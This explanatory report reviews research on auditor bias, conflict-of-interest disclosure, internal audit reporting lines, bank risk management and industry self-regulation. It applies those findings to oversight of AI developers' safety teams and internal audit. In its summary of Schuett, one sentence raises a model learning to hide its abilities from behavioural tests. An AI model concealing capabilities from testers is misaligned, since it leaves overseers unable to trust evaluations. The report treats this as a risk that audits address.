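The plants under the new system got all the changes at once, so the experiment shows that they worked as a package but not which of them made the difference. Testing four changes separately and in every combination would take 16 groups, with only about 30 plants in each. Duflo and colleagues judged their sample too small to test the changes one by one.

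They also expected each change to depend on the others. If plants can still choose their auditors, an auditor caught by the re-checks may lose little, because a reputation for leniency wins her more clients. If nobody re-checks the readings, a plant can secretly pay a randomly assigned auditor. And random assignment does not help if the fee is too low to pay for the measurements.

Some audit firms worked under both systems at once. The same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as within the limit at plants under the new system, so the improvement did not come simply from more honest firms joining the scheme. It also did not come from firms having more money to spend on good work, since they could have spent it at all their plants.

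The evidence that the accuracy bonus itself mattered is weaker. Reported pollution at plants under the new system had been falling, but it jumped by 0.26 standard deviations, relative to the comparison group, when the bonus began. This is consistent with auditors reporting high readings more honestly. But all the auditors became eligible for the bonus at the same time, so something else that changed at the start of the second year could also explain the jump.

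The re-checks serve much the same purpose as Rahman's planted faults, since an auditor cannot guess a changing pollution level without measuring it. They also rely on honest checkers, and Duflo and colleagues warn that the benefits might shrink over time if the engineering colleges began to collude with the auditors. Gujarat's regulator nevertheless found the results convincing enough to adopt random assignment and re-checks in January 2015, according to 3ie, a non-profit that supported the study.

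### Auditors who believe their own slanted judgements

Unlike a pollution reading, many audit questions have no right answer that a second person can measure, which makes bias harder to see. *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias* (Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman, 2010) reports three experiments on judgements of this kind.

The first experiment involved 139 professional auditors from one of the four largest accounting firms in the United States, nine of whom later withdrew their answers. They read five invented cases in which a company had used doubtful accounting and the rules gave no clear answer. Half were told to imagine that the company had hired them, and half that they were working for an outside investor. Those who imagined working for the company approved its accounts 29 per cent of the time, against 21 per cent for those who imagined working for the investor. When the auditors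 gave their own figures instead of judging the company's, the difference was in the same direction but was not statistically significant.

The gap of 8 percentage points is modest, but a line of text naming an imaginary client was enough to produce it. The auditors were also on guard against bias, since their consent form was titled "Auditor independence and bias" and they had recently moved from Arthur Andersen, an accounting firm that shut down after being convicted of obstructing justice.

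The second experiment tested whether people could set a bias aside when they had a financial incentive to. The researchers recruited 112 people through newspaper advertisements and campus flyers, and put them in groups of four: a buyer, a seller and an adviser to each. Everyone read the same information about a company for sale. The advisers first gave their clients an opinion of its value, then privately told the researchers what they really thought it was worth. An adviser earned an extra $3 if her private figure came within $3 million of an expert panel's valuation of $14 million.

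On average, the sellers' advisers privately valued the company at $17.6 million and the buyers' advisers at $9.8 million. The advisers were only partly aware of how much their role had affected them. Those working for sellers thought it had raised their valuation by about $0.9 million, and those working for buyers thought it had lowered theirs by about $0.1 million. These estimates add up to only about $1 million of the nearly $8 million gap.

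The researchers also varied how the advisers were paid. Some received a fixed $9, some earned more if their client got a better price, and some hoped for up to $10 of further business from the client. Pay affected what advisers told their clients. Only 17 per cent of those hoping for further business endorsed the client's valuation as it stood, compared with about half of the others. About two-thirds of the changes they suggested would have moved the price further in the client's favour. But the form of pay made no statistically significant difference to the private valuations.

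Pay may still bias people's beliefs. The experiment had only 56 advisers, about nine for each combination of role and pay, and the sums were small, so a moderate effect could easily have gone unnoticed. The experiment does show that bias can arise without a financial stake, because advisers on a fixed fee favoured their clients even though they gained nothing by it.

In the third experiment, with another 112 people, every adviser received a fixed $9. Some advisers never met their client, some sat beside the client and exchanged only paperwork, and some spent a few minutes getting to know the client first. The gap appeared again, at $16.5 million for sellers' advisers and $11.3 million for buyers' advisers. How well an adviser knew the client made no significant difference. The advisers were also overconfident. 57 per cent bet that their private figure was within $1.5 million of the experts'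 valuation, but only 25 per cent were right.

Moore and his co-authors suggest that arguments people have made for one side come to mind more easily when they later try to be neutral. People also tend to bring their beliefs into line with what they have already said in public. Alternatively, the advisers may have given private figures they did not believe in order to look consistent. The $3 accuracy payment gave them a reason not to do this, but it may have been too small to stop them.

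Unlike real auditors, the participants did not risk a lawsuit or prosecution for fraud. The researchers doubt that these threats would cancel the bias, because a lawsuit is distant and unlikely, while a client's displeasure is immediate. They conclude that removing partisan allegiances may be the only way to remove the conflict. *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence* (Moore, Tetlock and colleagues, 2006) had earlier named the process "moral seduction" to explain why professionals often do not notice how much a conflict of interest has compromised them.

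### Disclosure can make advice worse

Disclosing a conflict of interest is easier than removing it, but Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005) found in *The Dirt on Coming Clean* that disclosure can backfire. People who knew about an adviser's conflict still did not discount the biased advice enough, and disclosure could also make advisers more biased.

They propose two reasons. An adviser who expects her client to discount her advice may exaggerate further to make up for it. She may also feel that a client who has had fair warning can look after himself. Cain, Loewenstein and Moore examined both mechanisms in further experiments in *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (2011).

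Suppose an adviser wants a client to overvalue an item worth $10 (the numbers here are made up). If the client doesn't know about her conflict of interest, she says $12 and he believes her, so his estimate is $2 too high. If the conflict is disclosed, she says $16. He is now suspicious and subtracts $2, but his estimate of $14 is $4 too high. Disclosure has made him more careful but less accurate. It would have helped if he had subtracted more than $4, but he has no way of knowing how much she exaggerated.

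Later experiments differ on how common this is. In *Keeping a Clean Reputation*, Deck and Tracy studied advisers who told clients about the values of jars of coins, and who had both a reputation to protect and a reason to talk up one jar. They argue that compulsory disclosure can make matters worse, and that it may be unnecessary when advisers compete for clients. Cain and Banker (2020) review the evidence in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?* and suggest that results differ because disclosure works best in laboratory experiments that make it unrealistically clear that the adviser is lying on purpose. They think a conflict remains dangerous after disclosure in medicine, where a doctor may sincerely believe her own biased advice.

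A developer that says its own employees tested a model is disclosing a conflict of this kind. Readers then know to discount the results, but not by how much. Publishing the test logs is more useful because an expert can then check the work.

### Internal auditors and the people they report to

The auditors in Gujarat were outside firms. Internal auditors are closer to an AI safety team because they work for the company they check. The usual advice is for them to report to the board's audit committee, the directors who oversee the company's accounts and controls, rather than to the company's managers.

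Norman, Rose and Rose (2010), in *Internal audit reporting lines, fraud risk decomposition, and assessments of fraud risk*, tested this advice in an experiment with 172 experienced internal auditors. The auditors rated fraud risk lower when they reported to the audit committee than when they reported to management. They also thought that reporting a high risk to the committee was more dangerous for themselves than reporting it to management. A company's fraud risk does not depend on who reads the report, though the lower ratings were not necessarily the wrong ones.

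One plausible explanation is that managers can deal quietly with a problem an auditor brings to them, whereas a report to the board exposes them. If managers still influence her pay and daily work, she has good reason to be more careful about what she tells the board. Auditors who report to the board would then also need protection from managers.

An auditor's hopes of promotion may matter as much as her reporting line. Some companies use internal audit as a training ground for future managers, so an auditor may soon work for people she is now checking. In *An Experimental Investigation of the Interaction Effect of Management Training Ground* (2018), Hoos, Messier and colleagues gave 79 experienced internal auditors from the gaming industry a case in which management and the audit committee disagreed about a major investment. The experiment varied whether the audit department was a training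 ground and whom the auditors reported to. Each auditor rated the risks and made a recommendation.

When audit posts were not a training ground for management, the reporting line made no significant difference to the risk ratings. When they were, auditors who reported to management gave ratings closer to what management wanted than those who reported to the committee. Auditors in training-ground posts also made recommendations that were more favourable to the investment, as management wished. These results support the usual advice, but the auditors also, unexpectedly, gave more favourable recommendations to the committee than to management.

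An earlier experiment also casts doubt on relying on the board. Rose, Rose and Norman, in *Is the objectivity of internal audit compromised*, asked 74 internal auditors whether they would resist managers who wanted to use aggressive methods of booking revenue. The researchers varied how much control the board had over promotions from internal audit into senior management. According to Hoos and colleagues, auditors were less objective if they expected to move into senior management, and giving the audit committee more power also made them less objective. This raises a concern about proposals such as Caputo's, which would give a board a say in appointing AI safety staff, because staff may feel they have to please the directors who control their careers as well as their managers.

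Internal auditors may also be lenient about the attitudes of their most senior colleagues. *Effects of reporting relationship and type of internal control deficiency* (2018) reports an experiment in which internal auditors were less likely to call a problem a "material weakness", a label for serious failings, if it concerned the "tone at the top" than if it concerned a specific process. They may have feared the leadership, or they may have preferred findings they could prove, since a bad attitude is harder to document than a missing signature.

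It is less clear whether bonuses bias internal auditors. *The Impact of Internal Auditor Compensation and Role* (DeZoort, Houston and Peters, 2001) examined how external auditors plan their work when internal auditors are eligible for incentive pay. It therefore tested how far outsiders trust internal auditors with bonuses, not whether the bonuses affect the internal auditors' own judgement. In a survey of 1,600 internal auditors in North America, those with incentives tied to profit or revenue reported more job satisfaction and no loss of objectivity (Journal of Accountancy, *Internal auditors' job satisfaction higher with incentive pay, survey finds*, 2014). The advisers acknowledged about $1 million of a gap of nearly $8 million, which is a reason not to put much weight on the auditors' reports of their own objectivity.

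### Applying the results to AI safety teams

None of the people in these experiments worked on an AI safety team or applied a rule from which they were exempt. The closest evidence on exemptions is about people judging rules meant for them. Medical Xpress (2012) reported a study in which physicians showed a motivated bias when they assessed policies on their own conflicts of interest, and financial planners showed a stronger one. George Loewenstein, one of the researchers, said the idea for the study came from hearing objections to a hospital's policy and wondering whether they would seem as ridiculous if they were about a different field. An AI developer could test its exemptions in a similar way. For example, before it lets the safety team work without logging, it could ask the team whether a sales department should have the same permission for the same reasons.

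The Gujarat results depended on how auditors were paid, as well as on random assignment and re-checks. Random assignment and re-checks would also work inside a company. A manager in charge of a launch should not choose who tests the model, and a second tester can re-run a random sample of the tests on the same version of the model. The pay arrangement is harder to copy because the Gujarat auditors' fees no longer came from the plants they audited, whereas an AI tester's salary comes from the company whose model she is testing. Gujarat also had a regulator that could shut a plant down, while executives at an AI developer may be free to ignore a bad result.

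The experiments on internal auditors' reporting lines and careers are too mixed to support a simple rule. They give some reason to avoid using safety posts as a route into product management. They do not show that moving a safety team under the board would make its reports more candid, and in Norman and colleagues' experiment the equivalent move made auditors' reports less candid.

Unconscious bias is probably the hardest problem for a team to fix itself, because it appeared even among people who were paid a fixed fee and could earn more by being accurate. A safeguards team that assesses its own filter is much like the advisers who argued for a client and then tried to be neutral. The team may report what it honestly believes and still rate the filter too highly. Having the filter assessed by people who neither built it nor argued for the launch is more promising than threatening the builders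 with heavier penalties.

The bias could also run the other way. In Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman's study, advisers leaned towards whichever side they served, so safety staff who see themselves as advocates for caution may sincerely overstate a danger. An executive who overrules them could be correcting a bias or acting on one of her own.

**Illustration 3. Measuring bias takes a lot of data.** Suppose a company randomly assigns its reviewers to the launch team or a team that reports to the board, and gives each team a random share of a model's borderline transcripts. If the launch team passes more of them, its role is probably affecting its judgement. Suppose the true pass rates are 29 and 21 per cent, as in the experiment with professional auditors. To have a four-in-five chance of detecting this gap at the usual 5 per cent significance level, the company needs about 455 independent judgements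 from each team. It would need more in practice, because judgements by the same reviewer are not fully independent. With 50 transcripts per team, the company would probably find no significant difference and could wrongly conclude that its reviewers were unbiased.

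## Company statistics and staff surveys on internal oversight

Most of the experiments gave auditors invented cases. Company records cover real decisions over many years, through frauds and a banking crisis, so researchers can use them to check whether companies with stronger internal oversight do better. But nobody assigns strong oversight to companies at random. A cautious chief executive may appoint a powerful risk manager and also turn down dangerous deals, so the company could do well even if the risk manager achieves nothing.

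**Illustration 4. Risk managers who have no effect can appear to prevent disasters.** Suppose 100 banks are cautious and 5 per cent of them suffer a disaster, while another 100 are reckless and 25 per cent do. Eighty of the cautious banks and 20 of the reckless ones have a powerful risk manager, but the risk managers have no effect on whether a disaster happens. Among the 100 banks with a powerful risk manager, 9 suffer a disaster (4 cautious and 5 reckless). Among the 100 without one, 21 do (1 cautious and 20 reckless). A researcher who cannot tell which banks are cautious would conclude that having a powerful risk manager cuts the risk of disaster by more than half.

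### Risk managers at American banks

A bank's risk managers are like an AI safety team in that they work for the company, do not make its product, and have the job of objecting to profitable activities that could end badly. *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk* (Ellul and Yerramilli, 2012) examined whether American banks with stronger risk managers lost less in the financial crisis. It covered 72 listed companies that owned banks and together held 78 per cent of the banking system's assets at the end of 2007.

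Each bank received a score for every year from 1994 to 2009. A bank scored higher if it had a chief risk officer, and if that officer was an executive, was among the bank's five best-paid people, and had high pay relative to the chief executive's. It also scored higher if the board's risk committee met more often than average and had at least one independent director with experience in finance. The score is based on what these six items have in common. It therefore measures the status of a bank's risk managers and directors, not what they did.

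In 1994 only 40 per cent of the banks had a chief risk officer, but by 2008 all of them did. The officer was often not very senior. Across the period, the officer was among the bank's five best-paid people in only about a fifth of cases. In 69 per cent of cases, no independent director on the risk committee had worked in finance.

The main outcome was tail risk, the average fall in a bank's share price on the worst 5 per cent of trading days in a year. Banks that scored one standard deviation higher in 2005 and 2006 had about 11 per cent lower tail risk in 2007 and 2008. They also had fewer bad loans and higher profits. From 1995 to 2010, the same difference in score went with 5 to 13 per cent lower tail risk, depending on the method. Average tail risk was 4.7 per cent, so a stronger risk function would reduce it to between 4.1 and 4.4 per cent.

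The evidence is less clear on which decisions the risk managers changed. Banks with higher scores at first seemed to hold fewer of the private mortgage securities that set off the crisis, but the link was no longer statistically significant once Ellul and Yerramilli adjusted more carefully for bank size. They also found no link between the scores and the volume of derivatives trading.

Selection is the main threat to a causal reading. Ellul and Yerramilli looked for it using the Russian financial crisis of 1998, which gave badly hit banks a reason to improve. Risk management became stronger across the industry afterwards, but the banks that had done worst did not strengthen theirs more than other banks did, and their scores stayed lower over the next decade. This suggests that some banks have a lasting preference for risk, which leads them both to make dangerous bets and to keep their risk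 managers weak.

To deal with this, Ellul and Yerramilli compared each bank with itself in other years, which removes the effect of any part of its culture that never changes. Tail risk was still lower after years in which the bank's score was higher. But a bank's culture can change. After a bad year, for instance, its directors may decide both to sell risky assets and to promote the risk officer. Ellul and Yerramilli also predicted each bank's score from how much other banks of similar size had strengthened their risk management between 1998 and 2000. A bank does not choose what its peers do, so the predicted score should not reflect its own caution. Banks with higher predicted scores again had lower tail risk.

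This is the study's best evidence that risk managers affect a bank's risk, but it depends on the assumption that the peers' changes affected that risk only through the bank's own risk management. Banks of similar size may also copy each other's lending. Ellul and Yerramilli conclude only that changes in a bank's appetite for risk cannot explain the whole result.

The researchers also tried to separate the effect of the risk officer's power from that of the quality of the board's oversight. During the crisis, higher profits were associated mainly with a powerful officer, while lower tail risk and fewer bad loans were associated mainly with a more active and experienced board committee. When they compared each bank with itself over time, neither factor alone was significantly linked to tail risk. The study therefore gives an AI developer little guidance on whether to promote its head of safety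 or find better directors.

Banks with higher risk-management scores had better share returns during the crisis, but not in ordinary years. An executive who weakens the risk function may therefore see no fall in share returns for years. The study measures only losses to shareholders, not harm to outsiders.

A similar study of AI developers would be almost impossible because only a few companies build the most capable AI models. Ellul and Yerramilli had up to 16 years of records on 72 banks, and a crisis that hit all the banks at once, and they still could not fully separate causation from selection.

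### Internal auditors and misconduct by executives

The closest study of internal auditors is Ege's *Does Internal Audit Function Quality Deter Management Misconduct?* (2013), which examines whether they deter fraud and bribery by their own superiors. It uses confidential survey answers that heads of internal audit gave to the Institute of Internal Auditors. The sample has 1,398 yearly observations from 617 American companies between 2000 and 2009, and about half of the companies answered in only one year.

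Ege scored each audit team on six features. A team earned one point each if its staff had more experience, more professional certificates and more training than the median team's. It earned another point each for reporting to the board's audit committee, spending more than the industry average, and not serving as a training ground for future managers. He counted as misconduct cases in which American authorities alleged fraud, bribery or other intentional wrongdoing, and shareholder lawsuits that ended in a settlement. By this measure, 9.9 per cent of the observations involved misconduct.

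Audit teams scored 2.5 out of 6 on average in years with misconduct and 3.4 in other years. After Ege adjusted for the board, the external auditor and other company features, a team one standard deviation better than average was associated with a risk of misconduct about 2.3 percentage points lower, roughly a quarter of the 9.9 per cent rate. For a company that was otherwise average, the estimated risk was only 1.6 per cent, and a better audit team lowered that estimate by 0.5 points. Ege (2015), a version of the study published in *The Accounting Review*, reports the same link.

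Honest executives may hire better auditors. Ege tried to rule out this explanation by predicting a company's audit quality from something outside its control, but neither predictor he tried supported his result. The average quality of other companies' audit teams in the same industry predicted a company's own audit quality, but the predicted quality had no significant link with misconduct. Being listed on the New York Stock Exchange did not predict audit quality.

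Ege also looked at what companies did after their misconduct became public. These companies had worse audit teams than similar companies during the misconduct and then improved them, mainly by hiring more experienced and better qualified people. Ege takes this as a sign that the people who govern companies believe good auditors prevent misconduct. The companies may instead have wanted to satisfy the authorities. Ege mentions the drug company Amgen, which agreed to set up an internal audit programme as part of a settlement over illegal marketing. Either way, hiring better auditors after a scandal does not show that they would have prevented it.

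The data also include only misconduct that came to light. The estimate therefore understates the benefit if good auditors help expose wrongdoing, and overstates it if they help executives settle problems quietly before a regulator notices.

The companies in the sample also volunteered for the survey because they wanted to compare their audit teams with others. Ege expected them to be better run than most, but the evidence was mixed. Accounting misconduct occurred in 2.9 per cent of their company-years, compared with 1.7 per cent at similar companies that did not take part.

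### Competence and independence

Ege found that competent audit teams were associated with less misconduct, but objective ones were not. His measures do not support the conclusion that an AI developer should hire better testers and worry less about whom they report to.

Ege derived the two scores from statistical patterns in the six features rather than choosing what each score would contain. As a result, the "objectivity" score rises with the team's budget and falls with the hours its staff spend in training, although neither has much to do with objectivity. Using audit posts to train future managers bears on independence, yet this feature correlates more strongly with the competence score (0.59) than with the objectivity score (0.24). The competence score may therefore partly measure independence.

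The reporting line also hardly varied. From 2004, more than 90 per cent of the audit teams reported to the audit committee, up from about half in 2000. A study cannot easily detect the effect of an arrangement that nearly every company has. Ege warns against reading his result as evidence that objectivity does not matter.

Ismael and Kamel also found, in British companies, that competence did more than independence to limit accounting choices that inflate profits, but the subtitle of *Internal Audit Quality and Financial Reporting Quality* (2015) refers to the "joint importance" of the two. Competence and independence may well depend on each other in an AI safety team. A skilled tester may find a danger that nobody else hears about because her manager can rewrite her report, and an independent tester with little skill may never find the danger.

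Ege also reviews older experiments that tested deterrence more directly. In one from 1981, internal auditors did not deter managers from fraud, even when the auditors seemed aggressive. Another, from 1990, had 264 people make accounting decisions with no audit, an internal audit or an external audit. Competent internal auditors deterred misreporting only if the amount was large, the false entry overstated the company's assets and clearly broke the rules, and managers had relatively little to gain. AI developers often face the opposite conditions, since a manager may have a lot to gain from releasing a model on time, and whether the model crosses a danger threshold can be a matter of judgement.

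### Internal auditors and flattering accounts

Executives can also mislead investors without committing fraud, for example by choosing permitted accounting methods that make profits look better or steadier. Accountants call this earnings management. Prawitt, Smith and Wood (2009), in *Internal Audit Quality and Earnings Management*, measured the quality of internal audit with six features taken from the standard that external auditors use to judge internal ones. They looked for two signs of earnings management: an unusual gap between a company's reported profit and its cash flow, and a tendency to meet or barely beat analysts' profit forecasts. Companies with better internal audit showed less of both.

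Ege describes related earlier research, which found that companies that just missed their analysts' profit forecast had better audit teams than companies that just met it. One explanation is that good auditors make it harder to overstate profit by the small amount needed to meet a forecast. But executives who would rather miss a forecast than overstate profit may also be the ones who pay for good auditors.

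Selection can also work in the opposite direction. A study of Malaysian companies, *Internal audit function, board quality and financial reporting quality*, at first found that better internal audit went with larger accounting abnormalities. Companies with messy accounts have more need for good auditors, so this does not have to mean that auditors cause the abnormalities. Ellul and Yerramilli found traces of the same pattern among banks, where those with thinner capital and larger derivatives trading operations had stronger risk management.

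Ege notes that common measures of earnings management have little or no correlation with known cases of intentional misconduct. An audit team can therefore improve the accounts without doing much to restrain a determined executive. The equivalent at an AI developer would be a safety team that makes test reports more careful but has no influence on what the company releases.

### The chemical industry's promises

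Companies can also make promises together as an industry. In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), King and Lenox studied Responsible Care, a programme the American chemical industry's trade association started in 1989. The industry's reputation had collapsed after accidents such as the one in Bhopal, India, where a leak from a Union Carbide plant killed thousands. Every member had to adopt six codes with more than 100 management practices.

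The codes specified what companies had to manage but not what results they had to achieve. For instance, they required a continuing reduction in waste but let each company decide how much. Members assessed their own progress every year and sent the association a report signed by the chief executive, which no outsider had to verify. A member of the association's board called the approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist", and at the time of the study the association had never expelled a member company for failing to comply.

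King and Lenox could check the promises because federal law required plants to report their toxic emissions. They used reports covering 1987 to 1996 from 3,606 plants owned by about 1,500 companies. They weighted emissions by toxicity and compared each plant with others of similar size in the same narrow line of business.

Companies that polluted more than comparable companies were more likely to belong to the programme, as were larger and better-known ones. Members then improved more slowly than non-members relative to their sectors. The industry cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half over the decade and improved faster after the programme began. But only non-members improved faster than they had before, while members' rate of improvement did not rise.

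The evidence that the programme did harm is weaker than the evidence that it failed to help. When King and Lenox compared each company with itself over time, the negative effect was no longer significant. This comparison relied on the few companies that joined or left after 1990. King and Lenox still found no sign that joining made a company cleaner.

The kind of companies that joined could explain some of the result. Dirtier companies generally improved faster in the following year, perhaps because they had more cheap improvements left to make, so a programme with many dirty companies should have had an advantage. King and Lenox adjusted for this. But members may have looked dirtier only because they reported their emissions more fully. If so, they had fewer cheap improvements left than their figures implied, and their slow progress did not mean that they were shirking. The study also measures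 only toxic emissions, so it could have missed progress on workplace safety or emergency planning.

King and Lenox suggest that membership can hide poor performance. If all members have the same label, outsiders cannot easily tell the careful ones from the rest, and a company can enjoy the reputation without doing the work. *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities* (Lenox, 2004) warns that bad performers may join to hide among better ones, and that members may reduce their efforts after joining.

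By contrast, self-regulation in the nuclear power industry appears to have been more successful, according to King and Lenox's review of earlier research. They note that a government regulator could act on what the industry's own inspectors found, and that it once ordered a plant to shut down. This agrees with the formal model in which a threat from government makes self-regulators stricter. But the nuclear industry also had fewer companies and less competition, so the threat may not fully explain its success.

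By 2002, Responsible Care had added a mandatory security programme with third-party verification, according to Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002). King writes in Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* that successful programmes rely on pressure from campaign groups or the threat of regulation, and often use third parties to check compliance.

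An AI developer's safety framework has some of the weaknesses of the early codes, because the developer largely checks its own compliance. To compare developers as King and Lenox compared chemical plants, outsiders would need figures that every company had to report on the same basis, such as how often staff switched off safeguards and for how long.

### Pressure that company data miss

Statistics about reporting lines don't always show who is really in charge. Ege quotes a director who said in a 2009 survey of audit committee members that his company's head of internal audit "technically" answered to the committee's chair but added, "In reality, he reports to the CEO." A survey of reporting lines would probably count that audit team as independent. Ege also mentions cases from 2012 in which the American securities regulator implicated internal audit teams in helping managers commit misconduct.

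Auditors have reasons to yield to pressure. In an experiment by Norman, Rose and Rose, auditors gave lower fraud ratings when they reported to the audit committee, which Ege attributes to fear that the committee would overreact and that managers would retaliate. Ellul and Yerramilli describe a related problem at banks, quoting economists who thought that risk managers might be unable to stop traders from exploiting gaps in the bank's measurements, even though they knew the traders had an incentive to do so.

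Companies with strong internal oversight do better even though managers put the overseers under a lot of pressure. One reason both can be true is that the studies compare companies with each other, and an audit team that loses some arguments can still prevent more harm than a weak one. A strong team may also come under more pressure because it finds more that managers want to hide.

**Illustration 5. More pressure can go with better oversight.** Suppose two companies each have 100 serious problems in a year. At one, a strong audit team finds 80 of them. Managers press it to soften 20 findings and succeed with 10, so the board hears about 70 problems. At the other, a weak team finds only 30. Managers press it to soften 3 and succeed every time, so the board hears about 27. The strong team can truthfully report almost seven times as many cases of pressure, even though its board hears about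 more than twice as many problems.

A safety team's report that it faces no pressure should not reassure an AI developer's board. The team may have honest managers, but it may also be finding little or avoiding questions that would annoy anyone. The board can learn more by comparing how many findings appear in the team's drafts and in its final reports, and by asking who requested each change.

Surveys of staff can reveal pressure that company records omit, but the results depend heavily on the period the question covers. Suppose there is a 5 per cent chance each year that a manager will ask an auditor to drop a finding. The chance that this has happened at least once is 14 per cent after three years and 54 per cent after 15. A survey that asks whether it has "ever" happened would make long-serving internal auditors seem under much more pressure than staff at a young AI company, even if the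 yearly risk were the same. Asking about the past 12 months would be fairer.

A low response rate also makes survey results less certain. If a survey goes to 1,000 people, 200 answer and 100 of those report pressure, the headline figure is 50 per cent. But the true share could be from 10 to 90 per cent, depending on the 800 who did not reply. People with a grievance may be more likely to answer, while people who fear retaliation may stay silent. That fear is more reasonable in a small safety team, where a manager can guess who wrote an answer from the job it describes.

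An AI developer that wants honest answers to a staff survey should have an outside body collect them and withhold results for very small groups. The survey should also include people who have recently left, because those who resigned or lost their jobs after a dispute may know the most about pressure on staff.

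## Internal audit standards and proposals for AI developers

Managers pressured internal auditors long before AI safety teams existed, and the internal audit profession has written rules to resist that pressure. The Institute of Internal Auditors' *Complete Global Internal Audit Standards* (2024) took effect in January 2025 and includes several rules about who checks the auditors themselves.

### Protecting auditors from managers

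The head of internal audit, whom the Standards call the chief audit executive, reports directly to the board. The board authorises her appointment and removal, so a chief executive who dislikes her findings cannot dismiss her on his own authority. The board also gives her chances to speak to it without senior managers present. At least once a year, she must confirm to the board that her team is still independent and disclose anything that may have impaired its independence.

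Senior management may set the pay of the chief audit executive, who heads internal audit. Under the Global Internal Audit Standards, the board need only give management its views on the matter. A company can therefore comply fully with the rules on reporting and dismissal and still let the executives whose work internal audit reviews decide the chief audit executive's bonus.

The rules also bind auditors more tightly than directors, because a professional association cannot give orders to a company's board. The Standards call the board's role "essential conditions", which the chief auditor must discuss with the directors. If they reject one, she must explain how that could damage her work and record their reasons, but she cannot overrule them.

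Other rules stop auditors from judging their own work. The Standards presume that an auditor is not objective about an activity she was responsible for in the previous 12 months. A model tester who moves to internal audit in March should not audit her old team's tests until the following March. The cut-off is arbitrary, since someone who designed a filter may still feel attached to it after 13 months.

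In some companies the chief auditor also runs compliance or risk management. The Standards allow this if the audit charter, the document that sets out the team's powers, describes the extra job and its safeguards. Someone else, such as an outside firm that reports to the board, then has to check that area. If the extra job is temporary, an independent third party checks the area during the job and for 12 months afterwards. If Anthropic applied the requirement for a separate check to its Responsible Scaling Officer, somebody outside the officer's control would check whether the officer's approvals were sound, which the yearly outside review does not do.

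### Who audits the auditors

A qualified assessor from outside the company must examine the internal audit team at least once every five years. Two companies cannot satisfy this rule by assessing each other, but three or more may do so by assessing one another in a circle, much like Hurwicz's guards.

The chief auditor plans the assessment. The board approves the plan, including the assessor's competence and independence, and should receive the full results directly from the assessor. This is better than the old system in Gujarat, where plants chose their own auditors. But the chief auditor still has a large say in who examines her, unless the board picks the assessor itself.

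The check is also infrequent. Gomez and colleagues estimate that major AI models are released roughly 110 days apart, so about 16 would come out between one assessment and the next. A company may replace the full assessment with a self-assessment that an outsider validates. Both mainly test whether the team follows the Standards, and a team that follows them carefully can still overlook a dangerous exemption. A team that fails can no longer claim to conform to the Standards, and the board decides any further penalty.

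This is a modest external check, but AI safety teams have no professional body that imposes even this much on them.

### The argument for internal audit at AI developers

Schuett writes that most directors work part-time and rely for information on executives, who may tell them what they want to hear. Internal audit, the third line in the Three Lines Model, gives the board a second source. The chief auditor tells directors how far to trust the chief risk officer's estimate of the size of a risk.

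Auditors could, for example, find weaknesses in a developer's model tests. Schuett describes four ways these tests can mislead. The developer may never test for some abilities. Results from a laboratory may not carry over to the real world. The people who build a model often also test it during training, and they may play down bad results without meaning to. And a test of behaviour alone could fail if a model learned to hide what it can do. An auditor could examine how the developer chooses its tests and challenge generous readings of the results.

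An internal auditor could also check whether the company keeps to its safety framework. When Schuett wrote, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had all committed to pause if their safeguards were inadequate for a model's abilities. A pause is extremely expensive, so the staff who assess the safeguards have a strong incentive to find them adequate. By sitting in on their meetings and interviewing them, the auditor might learn whether they were treating the assessment as a formality.

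Schuett also proposes that internal audit act as a contact for whistleblowers. An engineer might hesitate to send an outsider details of a model's dangerous ability, because they could do harm if they spread. An internal auditor can receive those details within the company and take the concern to the board. Schuett concedes that this is not a typical job for internal audit. It also works only if staff believe that managers cannot find out from the auditor who made the report.

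He also concedes that internal audit adds friction. OpenAI spent six months on safety research, risk assessment and improvements before releasing GPT-4, and he thinks auditors might have found flaws that took further weeks or months to fix. He argues that such delays can also benefit the company, since Alphabet's shares lost 9 per cent, or $100 billion, after its chatbot Bard made mistakes in a public demonstration. This example gives his argument little support for severe risks, because investors saw Bard's mistakes at once, whereas a launch that slightly raises the chance of a catastrophe may cost shareholders nothing for years.

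Internal auditors can also be captured, since senior managers often find informal ways to influence them even when they are formally independent. Schuett therefore wants external auditors and independent red teams as well. The benefits of internal audit depend on the auditors' skill, and few people know both AI and auditing, so he suggests training auditors in AI and AI governance specialists in auditing.

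Schuett thinks the benefits outweigh these limits. His evidence that internal audit works comes from other industries, where honest executives may explain some of the benefit. He also mentions a worry about external audits that may apply here: an organisation can care more about being seen to have an audit than about what the audit achieves. Yet one reason he gives developers for setting up internal audit is that the first to do so would get most of the good publicity, and a company could get that publicity with a weak team. He does not want to rely on voluntary adoption, and thinks regulation may eventually have to require internal audit.

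### What to audit

Schuett does not settle how an internal audit team would work from day to day. Gomez and colleagues address this, starting with which risks the team should cover.

An audit of a model might check whether tests reveal the model's real abilities and whether its filters withstand attack. This examines the source of the danger directly, but it requires scarce specialists and can delay a release, and the results go out of date as people find new ways around the filters.

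Auditors can instead examine the systems around the model, such as access controls, logs and incident response. IT auditors already know how to do much of this work, and the findings stay valid longer. However, auditors may establish that the company would notice a defeated filter without learning how often filters are defeated.

Governance audits examine who may approve a release or override an objection, and what those people knew. They cost little because they rely mainly on interviews and documents, but they can miss what happens in practice. The credit-reporting company Equifax had risk registers and incident policies before its 2017 data breach, but still failed to patch known vulnerabilities. Auditing all three levels guards against this but costs the most in total.

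To check a safety team's exemptions, an internal auditor needs the access records and the approvals behind them, so auditing systems and governance matters more here than auditing the model. She may not get to them, because internal auditors concentrate on the highest-ranked risks. In a hypothetical risk register by Gomez and colleagues, staff misuse of an unreleased model scores 8, the lowest of five risks, while theft of the weights by a state scores 15. Their sample plan assigns 280 working days to three audits, none of them about internal misuse. The figures only illustrate the method, but a real register could easily rank internal misuse just as low, especially if the safety team supplies the ratings.

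### Who does the auditing

In-house auditors know how the company works and can review confidential information without it leaving the company. Outsiders may still dismiss their reports because the company is auditing itself. Auditors with the right skills may also come from the teams they would audit, in which case the 12-month rule applies.

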